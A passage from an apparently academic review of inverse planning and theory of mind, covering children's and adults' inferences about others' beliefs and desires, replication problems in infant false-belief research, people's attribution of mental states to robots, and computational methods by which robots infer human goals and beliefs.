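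Five-year-olds could also infer how hard an action was for someone when they knew what that person liked. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. Neither had tried to climb, but only the first puppet had a reason to. When the experimenters asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers.

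We learn most about what someone wants when they do something hard or refuse to do something easy. Someone who climbs a mountain for a view must value the view highly, whereas someone who glances out of a window may or may not. Two-year-olds seem to understand this. They saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first try and another succeed only after several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

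People act on the costs and rewards they expect, so explaining their choices also requires inferring their beliefs. In another experiment, two puppets each chose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and one of them then said "yuck". Four-year-olds could tell that this puppet was the one that had never seen the fruits before. An observer who ignored beliefs would have to conclude that the puppet had wanted something it disliked.

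A separate paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus*, tested adults' joint judgements of costs and rewards for agents moving through complex scenes. The model fitted these judgements better than simple goal inference did.

Inference is difficult when the same action can be explained by different costs and rewards. A person may climb a tree for the fruit, or because climbing is fun. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. The account also assumes that the actor isn't trying to influence what observers infer. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* gives the example of a seller who could learn a customer's favourite espresso from their choices and raise its price. A customer who foresaw this might hide the preference and so mislead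 a naive observer.

The evidence from infants is also weaker than it was in 2016. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cited findings that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, but *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a study by 37 laboratories, did not find this preference. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' experiments with older children do not depend on infants having it.

### Could simpler cues be enough?

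People may make judgements that look sophisticated without reasoning about minds. They may have learned associations such as "he wants what he walks towards" and apply them without considering what the person they are watching believes. The MotionHeuristic model tests this idea, and its score of 0.77 for beliefs shows that the idea can't be dismissed.

There are still some reasons to prefer the full model. MotionHeuristic's predictions for beliefs mostly fell into two clusters, so it could separate broad groups of scenes but missed the variation within them. It also needed 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and a new set of 48 in the second, while the full model used the same principles in both. Even with those 48 weights, it reached only 0.61 in the second experiment, with a wide 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.83. These results count against only one set of hand-picked cues.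 A richer set, or a neural network trained on many examples, might do much better, and Baker and colleagues suggest that such a network could learn to approximate their model quickly.

This kind of explanation is harder to apply when there is no movement to observe. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, note that people infer from a chewed pencil that someone was anxious, or from an open door that someone was in a hurry. Their model reconstructs what the absent person probably did and then infers the mental state behind it. It matched participants' judgements better than a simple cue-based model. In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, people saw only a game-show player's single decision to split the money or try to steal it. They readily judged both what the player cared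 about and what the player expected the opponent to do, and an inverse model made very similar inferences.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extends the approach from dots on a grid to hands and building blocks. In a preregistered experiment, participants saw an agent's action on a set of blocks and judged which of two structures the agent meant to build. In other trials, they saw the blocks before and after an action and judged which of two actions the agent had taken. These tasks are closer to what a person sees when watching a robot arm work. But they concern goals and actions, so they extend the account's treatment of planning more than its treatment of belief.

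### Do infants understand false beliefs?

Baker and colleagues tested only adults, but they describe the capacity they studied as appearing in some form in infancy. Much of the support for this came from experiments in which infants seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs, long before children pass spoken false-belief tests at about age four. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person who had not seen an object being moved searched for it in its new location.

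Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked at the place where a mistaken person was about to reach. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 160 toddlers, using the original films and working with two of the original researchers. A woman behind a panel with two windows watches a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes. In the warm-up films, a light and a sound come on, and she reaches through the window above the correct box. In the test film, the puppet takes the ball away while her back is turned. A toddler who keeps track of her belief should look to the side where she thinks the ball is.

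Only 49 of the 90 toddlers with usable data looked to the correct side in the second warm-up film, in which the woman knew where the ball was. Only 22 of those 49 looked to the correct side in the test, no better than guessing. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to reproduce the result, first with 48 two- and three-year-olds and then with 78 children aged 25 months.

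Another problem is that in one version of the films, the box where the woman believes the ball to be is also the last place the ball was before the puppet removed it. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* points out that viewers could pass this version by looking where the ball last was, and that it is the only version that has replicated robustly. The other version, designed to rule out that strategy, has been the hardest to replicate.

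A much larger study began with a simpler distinction, between an actor who knows something and one who doesn't. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in many laboratories. Participants watched one character chase another, who then hid. The adults' eye movements differed depending on whether the chaser knew the hiding place, but the toddlers' did not differ in the predicted way. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that toddlers looked towards the real hiding place in both cases, and more so when the chaser didn't know it.

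These failures are hard to interpret, because toddlers who don't predict an action at all can't reveal what they think the actor believes. Kampis and colleagues make this point about their own study, where toddlers did poorly even when the woman's belief was true. The 18-month-olds in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory* also showed no sign of predicting an agent's action correctly, whether the agent's belief was true or false. Even adults, who certainly understand false beliefs, were at chance in which side they looked to first in the false-belief films of *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*. The method therefore seems to be at fault, but the original evidence is still in doubt.

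Other methods have given more positive results. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports three experiments with 118 infants aged 15 months, who took account of two agents' false beliefs about which box held a toy when choosing between the agents. In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, 18-month-olds pointed to an object's location more often for a partner who had the wrong information than for one who had none. This makes sense because the uninformed partner would find the object half the time by guessing, while the misinformed one never would. Varga found that when an agent sought information about where an object was, infants looked longer if the agent already knew than if the agent was uncertain.

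Large multi-laboratory attempts to reproduce these findings would be useful, given what happened to the earlier findings. The newer findings may also have simpler explanations. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews several, including a rule that people go where they last saw something, and the proposal that infants "register" what another person has seen without representing a full belief. Registration would let infants track a belief in a limited way, but not work out how it relates to other mental states.

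Neither of these is enough to explain the food-truck student's walk. He goes to a place where he hasn't seen the Mexican truck, so the rule that people look for things where they last saw them doesn't apply. An observer has to combine what the student expects with what he wants. Adults clearly do this, but the infant studies don't settle when children begin to.

### Judgements and the thinking behind them

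A model can match people's answers without reaching them in the same way. Baker and colleagues accept this and describe their model as a *computational-level* theory, a term from the vision scientist David Marr. Such a theory specifies the problem people solve and what the answer should be, given the information they have, but not the steps they take to solve it.

Their program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires at once, which would be unmanageable in a more complicated setting. A person might instead start by treating all the student's possible beliefs as equally likely, infer his desires from the whole path, and then use those desires to work out what he must have believed. The two procedures could give much the same answers, and the experiments, which collected ratings after each scene, can't distinguish between them.

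People also have to know which possibilities to consider. In the experiments, the researchers supplied these, and the list was short because there were only three trucks and one hidden spot. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step with a program that proposes a model of the agent, adjusts it repeatedly and uses it to infer the agent's mental states. This makes inverse planning more widely usable, but it is not evidence that people construct their models this way.

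The assumption of rationality can also be questioned, because experiments in economics have repeatedly shown that people do not reliably maximise expected utility. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that their theory describes how people *think* others act, which can be correct even if others act differently. Baker and colleagues add that people may plan fairly efficiently when they walk to lunch, and that observers may wrongly expect the same efficiency in more complicated choices.

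A robot can use the model to predict what a person will infer from its movements if the model accurately describes what observers assume. But it can use the model to infer what the person wants only if the person behaves roughly as the model assumes, and evidence about observers' judgements can't establish that people behave this way.

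## Whether people treat robots as having beliefs and desires

The participants in these experiments watched students, puppets and cartoon aliens, which they could take for living things with minds. A robot can use inverse planning to make itself understood only if people reason about a machine in the same way. Someone who sees the arm at the table as just a mechanism, like an alarm clock, might never ask what it wants or has noticed.

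### Explaining what a robot did

In 2017, Thellman and colleagues directly compared judgements of a person and a robot. They gave 90 Swedish-speaking university students a questionnaire about eight events in a kitchen, each with a picture and a caption such as "Ellis mops the floor" or "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. On a scale from 1 to 7, the two groups rated the events almost equally intentional on average (4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot). The students who saw the robot rated Ellis as having somewhat less control over the behaviour than those who saw the woman did (4.08 against 4.61), especially over lying and being happy.

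The students also rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were for each event. Only 12 of the 56 comparisons between the woman and the robot showed a reliable difference, and nine of those concerned goals or dispositions. The table gives average ratings for the four events with the largest differences in how plausible a goal seemed.

| Event | Conscious goal, woman | Conscious goal, robot | Disposition, woman | Disposition, robot |
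|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Is frustrated over cooking | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Students doubted that a person or a robot would burn a cake on purpose, but they doubted it less for the robot. Perhaps they assumed that a robot does only what somebody programmed it to do. They were less ready to attribute the robot's failure to a mistake, which amounts to giving it a higher β in the softmax rule. If so, people may think a clumsy robot's mistakes are deliberate. The lower ratings for dispositions matter less here, because inverse planning doesn't need dispositions. The Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean "personality trait", and students may have been reluctant to attribute personality traits to a robot.

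The captions limit what this study can show about inference. A student who reads that Ellis "lies" or "is frustrated" is told the mental state and only has to judge what might have caused it.

De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, looked at how people explain robot behaviour. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, set out the kinds of explanation that this research distinguishes. "It went left because it wanted the red cup" gives a desire as the robot's reason, and "because it thought the blue cup had gone" gives a belief. "Because a motor jammed" gives a cause that isn't a reason. People can also leave out the mental verb and say "because the blue cup had gone". This still explains the movement by something the robot took to be true,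 so counting words like "thought" would miss some of the beliefs that people attribute.

*Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) reports De Graaf and Malle's conclusion that people use the same "conceptual toolbox" for robots and humans. This is encouraging for inverse planning, which needs people to think in terms of both beliefs and desires. But people may not use each concept equally often. Someone who mentions only what the robot wanted may not have tried to work out what it knew.

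### Games, open endings and sliders

Other researchers have found a wider gap between people's responses to humans and to machines. In *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, Wykowska (2020) reviews a brain-imaging experiment in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a human, a robot and a computer program. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* explains that the experiment varied the kind of opponent the players believed they faced. Brain areas that researchers associate with mentalising, or reasoning about others' mental states, responded only to the human.

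Wykowska also reviews work by Levin and colleagues, who gave people scenarios with open endings. People attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to a robot or a computer. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people 34 sequences of three photographs in which the humanoid robot iCub did something ordinary. People responded on a slider between a mental description and a mechanical one. According to Wykowska, they leaned towards the mechanical description more for the robot than for a human, though mental descriptions of the robot were "not uncommon".

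These results conflict less than they seem to, because the measures require different judgements. The slider makes people trade one description against the other. Someone who thinks that iCub wants the ball *and* that its program makes it reach has to choose a point somewhere in the middle. The students who rated Ellis did not have to make this trade-off and saw only one kind of actor, so nothing prompted them to rate the robot lower. Some people may also choose the mechanical description because they doubt that the robot literally has a mind, even if they would readily use its goals to predict its behaviour. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies are designed to find out whether people believe a robot's mind exists, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

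The game has a different weakness. *Beyond human-likeness* reports a later version in which the researchers told players that the computer had no algorithm for winning, so players had no reason to work out its strategy. If people mentalise less about such an opponent, they may be responding sensibly to it, and could still reason about the goals of a robot that is visibly trying to do something.

In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, although this pattern seems to depend on whether the machine interacts socially. Attribution also varies with the person's age and motivation, and with the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. The researchers trace some conflicting findings to differences between what people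 report and what their brain activity or non-verbal behaviour indicates.

A robot designer needs to know whether people can predict what the robot will do, which questionnaires and brain scans don't directly measure. If a robot arm bends left to signal that it is reaching for the red cup, the signal succeeds if the person predicts the red cup, regardless of their questionnaire answers or which part of their brain is active.

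### Looks, behaviour and conversation

*Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) tested whether people become steadily more willing to see a mind in a face as it looks more human. It used photographs blended in steps of 10 per cent, from a mechanical robot face to a humanoid one and from there to a human face. Online, 160 people rated whether each face looked alive, looked as if it had a mind, and belonged to something that would feel pain, like to spend time with friends or be interesting to talk to. Ratings stayed flat from the mechanical robot to the humanoid and rose only when human features were blended in.

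A designer who gives a robot a more humanoid head may therefore gain nothing on these questions. But the questions are demanding for a machine, which can have a goal without feeling pain. *Mind Perception in HRI* cites a study in which people rated a robot above a dog, a frog and a chimpanzee for agency, roughly the capacity to plan and act. The same people rated it lowest, tied with God, for experience, the capacity to feel, but inverse planning requires only agency.

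Still photographs also leave out movement, which was enough to make people see minds in Heider and Simmel's triangles. In Abubshait and Wiese's *You Look Human, But Act Like a Machine* (2017), participants saw a human or robot face look towards one side of a screen, then responded to a target that appeared on one side or the other. The face looked towards the target's side either 80 per cent of the time or only half the time. Wykowska reports that how strongly people followed the gaze depended on how reliable it was, not on whether the face was human. In *Beyond human-likeness*, the players saw videos of their opponents reacting to wins and losses. One robot had a humanoid body but only lights for eyes, while the other looked like a machine but had expressive pixelated eyes. The study concluded that how social a robot seems matters more than how human it looks.

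How people respond to a robot also depends on what they believe is producing its behaviour. In experiments by Wiese and colleagues, participants followed a robot's gaze more readily when they thought a human controlled its eyes than when they thought a program did, even though the picture on the screen was the same.

However, knowing where behaviour comes from doesn't always affect people's inferences as it should. Edwards and Edwards had 231 American adults, none of whom opposed legal medical marijuana, watch a one-minute speech on the subject by a human or by Pepper, a humanoid robot. Some were told that the speaker had chosen which side to argue, and others that the side was assigned. An assigned speech reveals nothing about what the speaker thinks, so it shouldn't affect judgements of the speaker's attitude. Yet after an assigned speech *against* legalisation, people rated the robot's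 true attitude at 2.48 on a scale from 1 (firmly opposed) to 7 (firmly in favour), and the human's at 4.00, the midpoint. For both speakers, ratings differed little between chosen and assigned positions.

This looks like a failure of inverse planning, and it partly is when the speaker is human. But people may have reasoned that the robot has no opinions except those somebody programmed into it, so its speech would be the best available evidence of its "attitude". We can't tell from the questionnaire whether people reasoned this way or made a real mistake.

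Robots that converse can also state their beliefs and desires, but people don't always accept these statements. Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots*, give the example of a robot that calls a cake delicious when everyone knows it doesn't eat. In their online study, participants saw either a lifelike android or a small, more mechanical robot, described as either running on AI or remotely controlled by a person. They rated how well it could understand 90 matters, such as the enjoyment of food. In all four combinations, the senses participants attributed to the robot helped to predict how far they credited it with opinions.

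Sakamoto and colleagues note that researchers increasingly use large language models to produce this kind of small talk, which makes it easy to give a robot opinions. Their own participants only watched a robot say hello for about seven seconds, so the study measured what people expect before a conversation starts. An hour of fluent talk might well change those expectations.

### Misjudging what a robot can see

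People who accept that a robot acts on beliefs can still be wrong about which beliefs it has. Thellman and Ziemke's *The Perceptual Belief Problem* is named after the difficulty of judging what a robot knows about its surroundings through its perception. We can usually rely on our own senses as a guide to what another person perceives, but a robot may have cameras that miss things in plain view, or sensors that pick up things no human could see.

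Suppose the arm at the table belongs to a robot with a depth camera in its head that tends to miss clear glass. A drinking glass stands between the gripper and the red cup. Before each reach, the software turns the head towards the place where the gripper will go, so the robot faces the glass. The person sees this and concludes that the robot knows the glass is there. An efficient actor that wants the cup and knows about the glass will go around it, so the person expects the robot to do the same and leaves the glass where it is. But the camera has missed the glass, so the arm goes straight for the cup and knocks the glass over.

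The person reasoned as the food-truck model predicts. The model assumes that the actor notices everything in a straight line of sight, and only this assumption was false for the robot. After the accident, an observer who still holds that assumption can explain the movement only as a slip or a wish to break the glass.

*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) studied such assumptions with a false-belief task. Participants watched videos in which the robot Pepper pointed to one of two containers when asked where a ball was. In the test, an experimenter pulled a curtain in front of Pepper and moved the ball to the other container. An eye tracker recorded whether participants looked at one of the robot's arms before it moved, and this look counted as their prediction of which arm it would move.

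When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who made a prediction expected the robot to point to the old location. They assumed that the robot, like them, could not see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, four of ten expected the old location and six the new one. People may have had no idea whether the robot could see through clear plastic, but ten predictions are too few to rule out a moderate leaning either way.

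A second experiment used the opaque curtain and noisy containers, so a person behind the curtain could have worked out from the sounds where the ball had gone. Thellman and Ziemke report that all eight people who made a prediction assumed the robot could do this too. The result needs some caution because the paper is inconsistent about which arm would show that the robot had heard the move.

The method is related to the one that gave unreliable results with toddlers, and here too most participants made no measurable prediction. On average, only 38 per cent made one in a given test. Those who did seem to have followed the task, since 20 of 22 predictions were right in an earlier trial where the robot had plainly seen the ball. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that some people start by assuming a humanoid robot has human senses when they predict what it will do, but they provide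 little evidence about the majority who didn't look at either arm in time.

### Inferring what kind of mind it is

An observer could treat the robot's senses as one more thing to infer. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, propose a model that does something close to this. Ordinary inverse planning takes the kind of mind for granted and infers what is in it. Their model considers several kinds of mind, each with its own account of how behaviour comes about, and applies Bayes' rule to the kinds:

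P(kind of mind | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | kind of mind) × P(kind of mind)

In a test of the model, people watched short videos in the style of Heider and Simmel's film and had to infer what the agent's mind could represent. They did so accurately from just a few seconds of video.

The example of the glass shows how this would work for a robot, using illustrative numbers. At first, the person thinks it 90 per cent likely that the robot can see glass. A robot that can see the glass goes round it 95 per cent of the time, and one that can't goes straight 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how the person's view changes if the robot goes straight twice and somebody replaces the glass in between.

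| Straight reaches so far | Chance that the robot can't see glass | Chance that the next reach will be straight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 68% | 66% |
| 2 | 98% | 93% |

One accident is enough to make blindness to glass the more likely explanation, because a robot that could see the glass would have been very unlikely to move that way. The person might also consider a third possibility, that the robot sees perfectly well and might want anything, including to break glasses. This could explain the accident, but it would explain almost any other movement equally well, so each movement supports it only weakly.

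Thellman and Ziemke's third experiment has the same structure, although they didn't design it to test this model. Participants repeatedly watched a robot that behaved as if it could see through the opaque curtain, or as if it could not see through the transparent one. Only 26 per cent of their predictions were correct in the first trial, compared with 64 per cent in the second and between 69 and 75 per cent in later trials. So people learned a good deal from a single surprise, as the model predicts. An ideal observer would have kept improving, but with only 20 to 26 predictions in each trial, it is hard to tell whether people stopped learning.

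A robot's makers could also tell people what it can see, which in the model changes the probabilities the observer starts with. In a fourth experiment, some participants read a statement before each test, for instance that the robot "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". They got 24 of 38 predictions right, against 16 of 36 for participants who read nothing. A difference of this size could easily arise by chance, so Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information may be of limited value. That seems too pessimistic, because the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit overall, and in the test with the opaque curtain the statement raised the share of correct predictions by 42 percentage points.

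Observers can also credit a robot with a richer mind than it has. Thellman and de Graaf describe an online experiment in which 155 people watched someone distract the robot Pepper and move a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's behaviour by its belief that the person was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, which few robots have the software to form. The participants who gave this explanation were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. The researchers didn't control who drew this conclusion, so people who are quick to suspect deception may simply also be quick to turn down a bad deal.

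## How a robot infers what a person wants and believes

A robot that can work out what a person wants can help before the person asks. Here the robot is the observer and the person is the actor. The robot's inferences depend on a forward model, which predicts what someone with given beliefs and desires will do (Ho and Griffiths, 2021, *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*). This model has to describe how people act, whereas the maze and food-truck experiments tested only how observers *expect* others to act.

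### One cycle, from watching to helping

Suppose a person is laying the table for either soup or steak, and a robot can fetch bowls or plates. One cycle of inference and help has four steps:

1. The robot lists the candidate goals, soup and steak, and gives each a starting probability of 50 per cent.
2. A planner predicts what a person with each goal would do. Someone serving soup goes to the spoon drawer first 80 per cent of the time, and someone serving steak does so 20 per cent of the time.
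3. The person goes to the spoon drawer, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of soup to 80 per cent.
4. The robot compares the expected results of helping, asking and waiting, and picks the best.

The last step depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose fetching the right dishes saves the person 10 seconds, fetching the wrong ones wastes 20, and answering a question takes 4. The table shows how many seconds the person can expect to save.

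| Probability of soup | Fetch bowls now | Ask, then fetch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 6 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 94% | 8 | 6 | 0 |

At 80 per cent, the robot should ask. A second action that favours soup just as strongly raises the probability to 94 per cent, and then it should simply fetch the bowls. If the person is on the phone and a question would cost 12 seconds, asking does more harm than good, so at 50 per cent the robot should wait. (Waiting is really worth a little more than zero, because the person's next action may settle the matter for free.)

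A robot can also have reasons to act that are unrelated to the person's current goal. Buyukgoz, Grosinger and colleagues (2022), in *Two ways to make your robot proactive*, give the example of recommending an umbrella because rain is forecast. Their robot predicts how a situation will develop with and without its help, so it may act now, later or not at all. They also cite a study of a robotic shopping assistant in which users preferred medium initiative to high or low initiative. For simplicity, their system assumes that people are rational, although they acknowledge that people often are not.

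### Mistakes that point to the wrong goal

A model that assumes people are perfectly rational gives a probability of zero to every action except the best one. If someone serving steak opens the spoon drawer by mistake, the model rules out steak for good. The softmax rule avoids this by allowing for mistakes, but it treats each one as a separate accident by someone who has already planned every step. People more often plan a few steps, carry them out and then plan again, so their mistakes can last for many steps and look purposeful.

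Ho and Griffiths describe the dilemma this creates for an engineer. The theory that people are rational applies to any new situation, but it is false. Psychologists' long lists of biases are more accurate, but it is hard to know which bias will matter in a new situation. *Resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and thinking power, is meant to be both general and accurate.

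*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of this kind, in which the actor searches for a plan until it reaches a limit that varies at random. It then follows the best partial plan it has found and searches again when that plan runs out. The search is also slightly random, so the actor sometimes explores a poor option.

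They tested the model on a maze game in which the actor wants one of three gems. Locked doors may block the way, and each key opens only one door. In one maze, the actor wants the blue gem but has to turn back for a key it should have collected earlier. People at first thought the actor wanted the yellow gem, then switched to blue when it turned back, and the limited-planning model's inferences changed in the same way. The softmax model still rated yellow as most likely, because under that model an actor heading for yellow could quite plausibly undo its own steps by accident.

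*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) includes a scenario in which the actor makes a mistake it can't undo. The red gem is behind two doors, and the actor spends a key on the first door instead of collecting the other two keys, so it gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 people in the analysis recognised that the actor wanted the red gem. At that moment, the softmax model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, the only gem the actor could still reach without a key.

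For example, the softmax model might give an actor that wants the red gem a 1 per cent chance of opening the door, because that is a terrible move for reaching red. It might give an actor that wants the yellow gem a 5 per cent chance, because the door is only a pointless detour. If the two gems were equally likely to be the goal beforehand, yellow is now 83 per cent likely. A model with limited planning allows that an actor that wants red may not have thought as far as the second door, which might raise the 1 per cent to 30. If the 5 per cent stays the same, red is then 86 per cent likely. A helpful robot should bring this actor another key, but a robot that uses the softmax model might clear the way to the yellow gem instead.

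Alanqary and colleagues also modelled mistakes about the goal itself. In a second game, the actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and produces "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People recognised the intended word despite the wrong order. The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across 16 paths in each game, the full model's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.87 in the gem game and 0.86 in the word game. In the earlier pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which had ten paths and only eight people, the correlation was 0.89 for limited planning and 0.51 for softmax. The researchers designed many of these paths to contain mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary behaviour. In the word game, the softmax model worked well for poor plans that took only a move or two to correct. The more elaborate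 model seems most useful when a mistake lasts a long time or can't be undone.

All these correlations again compare a model with observers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ran their method on games that five people had played, with 30 paths each. Three quarters of the way along a path, the method ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in the word game. This test is more relevant to a robot, though five players are very few.

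### Making the inference fast enough

A robot has to finish its inference while its help is still useful. The standard method calculates in advance how good every action is in every state for every possible goal, so the amount of calculation grows with the number of states. The gem maze has about 100,000 states, and a computer-security task in the same study has about 10³⁰.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of this work by sampling. Their program keeps a small set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the person acts, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action. It extends a plan only when the person reaches its end or does something it doesn't cover. It can also drop unlikely guesses and bring back a goal it dropped too soon.

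With ten guesses per goal, the program took an average of 0.86 seconds per step in the gem maze, compared with 154 seconds for a softmax method. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time, while the softmax method was still at chance because its calculations had not converged. Sampling helps less in small problems. In a taxi game with 125 states, the softmax method was faster and, late in the trip, more accurate.

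Sometimes the robot hasn't seen the person do anything yet. If it enters a room and finds someone standing near a cupboard, it has to infer both where the person came from and where they are going. An earlier method by Lopez-Brau and colleagues generates complete paths and discards those that miss the observed position. It used more than 300,000 paths per goal in a grid of only 7 by 7 squares.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, instead start from the observed position and sample one path forwards to the goal and another backwards to a possible starting point, so every complete path passes through that position. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. At each step backwards, the program is more likely to choose positions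 from which the person would probably have moved to the current one. It then corrects for this uneven sampling, so the estimates remain right on average.

Ten samples per goal were enough for good inferences in the mazes but gave only a rough answer in a game with lettered blocks. Chandra and colleagues measured the distance between these estimates and ones based on 1,000 samples, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was between 0.03 and 0.16 in the mazes and 0.36 in the block game, where the older method scored 0.99. The model's inferences also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people. However, the program still evaluates each goal in turn, so a long list of goals would slow it down.

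### Combining words with actions

People who want help usually say so, but they often leave out what they think is obvious. If someone asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, a robot can work out which one they mean from what they are doing.

*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models an outsider who watches a person and a robot work together and infers their goal. The model's inferences correlated at 0.96 with those of 120 participants, and both the model and the participants found the right goal sooner when they had the person's instructions to the robot. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), the robot itself infers the goal. The method, CLIPS, assumes that the person makes a plan for both partners,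 carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few important steps.

For each possible goal, CLIPS computes how likely the person's actions would be if they were following a plan to reach it. A large language model estimates how likely they would be to use the words they did to express steps from that plan. CLIPS multiplies the two probabilities. If the actions are three times as likely under one goal as under another, and the words four times as likely, the odds of the first goal over the second increase by a factor of twelve. The robot then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain possible.

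The robot has to leave its own behaviour out of the evidence. If it has stood still so far and treats this as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person wants something that needs no help, and would keep standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 test problems for a gem maze with two players and 25 for a simulated household. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the person's true goal.

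| Evidence used | Gem maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The study's 100 human raters averaged 0.67 in the maze. GPT-4V, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), scored only 0.29, but it is too old to be good evidence about current models. In the maze, the other methods that the researchers ran to completion took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as CLIPS to reach the person's goal.

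CLIPS could fill in missing details. When the person put three plates on the table and asked for "the forks and knives", the right response was to bring three of each. CLIPS could also help without knowing the person's goal. In one problem, the person asked the robot to unlock a red door when there were two. The robot unlocked the one that led to both the blue and the green gem, since this was useful whichever gem the person wanted.

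The results depend partly on how the researchers set up the tests. They wrote many of the instructions to be ambiguous, which favours a method that can use context. In the efficiency tests, a program played the person and followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumes people do. CLIPS also can't ask questions, so it lacks the "ask" option in the soup and steak table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name this as something to add.

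### When a false belief is worth correcting

To help someone, a robot may need to know what that person believes. In an example from *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing as long as his mistake doesn't affect what he is doing. Once he fails to find the apple, the robot brings it to him from the refrigerator.

The robot has to keep one record of where things are and another of where each person thinks they are. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a simple way to compare them. The robot marks an object if its real position is too far from every place where the person believes there is an object of that kind. A language model then picks out the marked objects that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot mentions only those.

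The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) tests whether a difference in belief would affect the shared task. If it would, the robot communicates only the facts needed to correct it, so the person may keep other false beliefs that do no harm. The robot also stays silent if it predicts the person will soon see the facts for themselves. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) extends this to beliefs the person doesn't hold yet. Its planner works out what the person would believe after each possible course of action, so the robot can arrange the task to avoid a misunderstanding. The computation grows quickly, which limits the method to short face-to-face tasks.

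Deciding when to help is still difficult for robots. Zhang and colleagues tested robots in simulated homes where they had to help at the right moment and otherwise do nothing. Vision-language models that responded directly to each new observation had a precise intervention rate below 12.1 per cent and a task accuracy below 3.8 per cent. A system that kept a table of each person's beliefs reached 36.6 and 14.4 per cent. Tracking beliefs separately thus seems to help a good deal, but a robot with these scores would be of little use in a real home.

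### Language models as proposers and judges

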